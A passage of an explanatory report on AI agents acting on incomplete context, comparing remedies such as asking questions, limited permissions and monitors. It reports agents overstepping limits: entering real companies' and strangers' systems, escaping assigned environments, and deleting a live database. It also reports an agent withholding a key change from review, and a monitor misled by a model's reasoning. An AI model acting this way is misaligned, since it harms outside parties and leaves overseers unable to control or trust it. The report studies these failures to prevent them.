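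A reminder to stay within its assigned systems kept Mythos 5 from leaving them 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time after three more steps of its own work. Lemkin's code freeze may have lost its effect in a similar way, though nobody has tested this.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that it had reached a real company, whose name closely resembled that of the fictional target, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's system from 69 to 23 percent, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero. The model mainly lacked knowledge of its context, since it was wrong about what it was allowed to do and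 had not checked.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, and had recklessly pursued their tasks despite the possible harm. Their training partly explains this, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and a model that is unsure may reasonably start by assuming it is in one. But that does not justify dismissing nearly every sign to the contrary, or taking harmful actions while any real doubt remains.

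Anthropic was judging its own products and considers its evidence about the models' internal states weak. The replays are more convincing because they measured what the models did when their information changed. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to investigate independently.

The exercises also lacked a reliable way to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end the session, but another configuration mistake stopped the command from working. The model tried seven more times and meanwhile got into a stranger's computer. In replays of a different incident, an internal research model had a working way to quit and always used it within four turns of losing its target. Klein and colleagues argued in 2004 that a machine must be able to signal when it can't do its part.

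### What remedies achieve and what they cost

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from tasks and let agents question a simulated user, to measure how much asking helped and how many times the agents interrupted the user. The table compares their results with evidence on other remedies. The models and tasks differ, so the figures are not a ranking of the remedies.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
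|---|---|---|
| Asking first | Claude Opus 4.5 solved 78% of tasks instead of 47% (Pu and colleagues) | It interrupted the user in 73% of runs |
| Stating assumptions | When researchers asked who had authorized it, Opus 4.7 always conceded that it lacked permission (Anthropic) | Someone has to challenge the assumption |
| Planning before acting | GPT-5.2 made about 4% more partial progress when critical details were missing and it could ask (Pu and colleagues) | It asked questions in 80% of runs, and a simpler method solved more tasks overall |
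| Repeating earlier details in every message | GPT-4o's score rose from 59 to 65, against 93 with complete instructions (Laban and colleagues) | Messages grow longer, and most of the loss remains |
| Automatic limits on actions | Claude Code's checks would have blocked 66%, 55% and 7% of actions in three incidents (Anthropic) | Checks can block legitimate work and miss harmful actions |

Asking questions has the clearest benefit, but asking more is not always better. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 percent of runs on the tasks that Opus 4.5 attempted, and gained less from each question than the other models did. Pu and colleagues also varied how they described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It asked 266 questions when the user was a supervisor waiting to help and 124 when the user was a busy executive, but kept about two thirds of the benefit with the executive.

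Agents can also ask questions late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 to 50 percent of the way through the work, when an agent may already have done a good deal of work based on a wrong guess.

Companies have a commercial reason to discourage models from asking questions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that had been penalized for asking unnecessary questions. That version had also missed some training on accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the released version much more usable, but the company now considers omitting that training a mistake.

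Stating an assumption interrupts people less, because work can continue while they read it. None of these studies tested this remedy by itself, and a model may later treat its own written assumption as a fact. Asking for the source of an assumption seems more useful, as in the exchange with Opus 4.7, though that took place in a replay and did not prevent any harm.

Showing a plan to a person has a similar weakness. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of its requests for permission. Many of those approvals are no doubt correct, but people who almost always click "yes" may stop reading the requests. Review also fails when the agent skips it, as when Lemkin asked to see every change in advance and the agent did not show him the most important one.

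Memory helps if it preserves what the user said and leaves out the model's discarded guesses. The running memory that Luo and colleagues trained is more promising than repeating everything. But a model may not follow an instruction even when it is stored. Mythos 5 still had the reminder about its assigned systems three turns later and often did not act on it.

Limited permissions are the best protection against irreversible mistakes, because they work even if the agent misunderstands or disobeys. An agent with no access to a live database can't delete it. Replit responded to Lemkin's case by separating databases and making it safer to restore earlier versions, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. But somebody has to set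 the limits correctly, and each limit restricts what the agent can usefully do.

Automatic monitors can make the same mistake as the agent they check. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it could not. Reading the reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* had a similar flaw, because it compared two estimates based on the same instruments.

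### Whether more capable models will close the gap

There is good evidence that newer models handle missing information better. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished complete from incomplete descriptions with up to 89 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for its predecessor. Anthropic simulated its incidents and tried to provoke bad behavior in the simulations. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 percent. In a separate test, attempts to get out of an assigned environment fell from 59 percent to zero.

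But capability does not fully explain these improvements. The older Claude Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21 percent of the same runs, far fewer than Mythos 5. Anthropic found that training on when to stop made models less likely to explain away evidence. Laban and colleagues found that strong models lost about as much performance as weak ones when requests arrived in pieces. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth of five models when information was missing or ambiguous.

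Better models will probably find many of the missing facts that are written down somewhere they can search. For example, an agent asked to delete an old customer database could find the minutes of the meeting at which the company decided to keep it. But if the database is needed for an audit that the manager knows about and has never written down, even an excellent agent can learn this only by asking. Whether it asks will depend partly on how much its developers and users mind the interruption.
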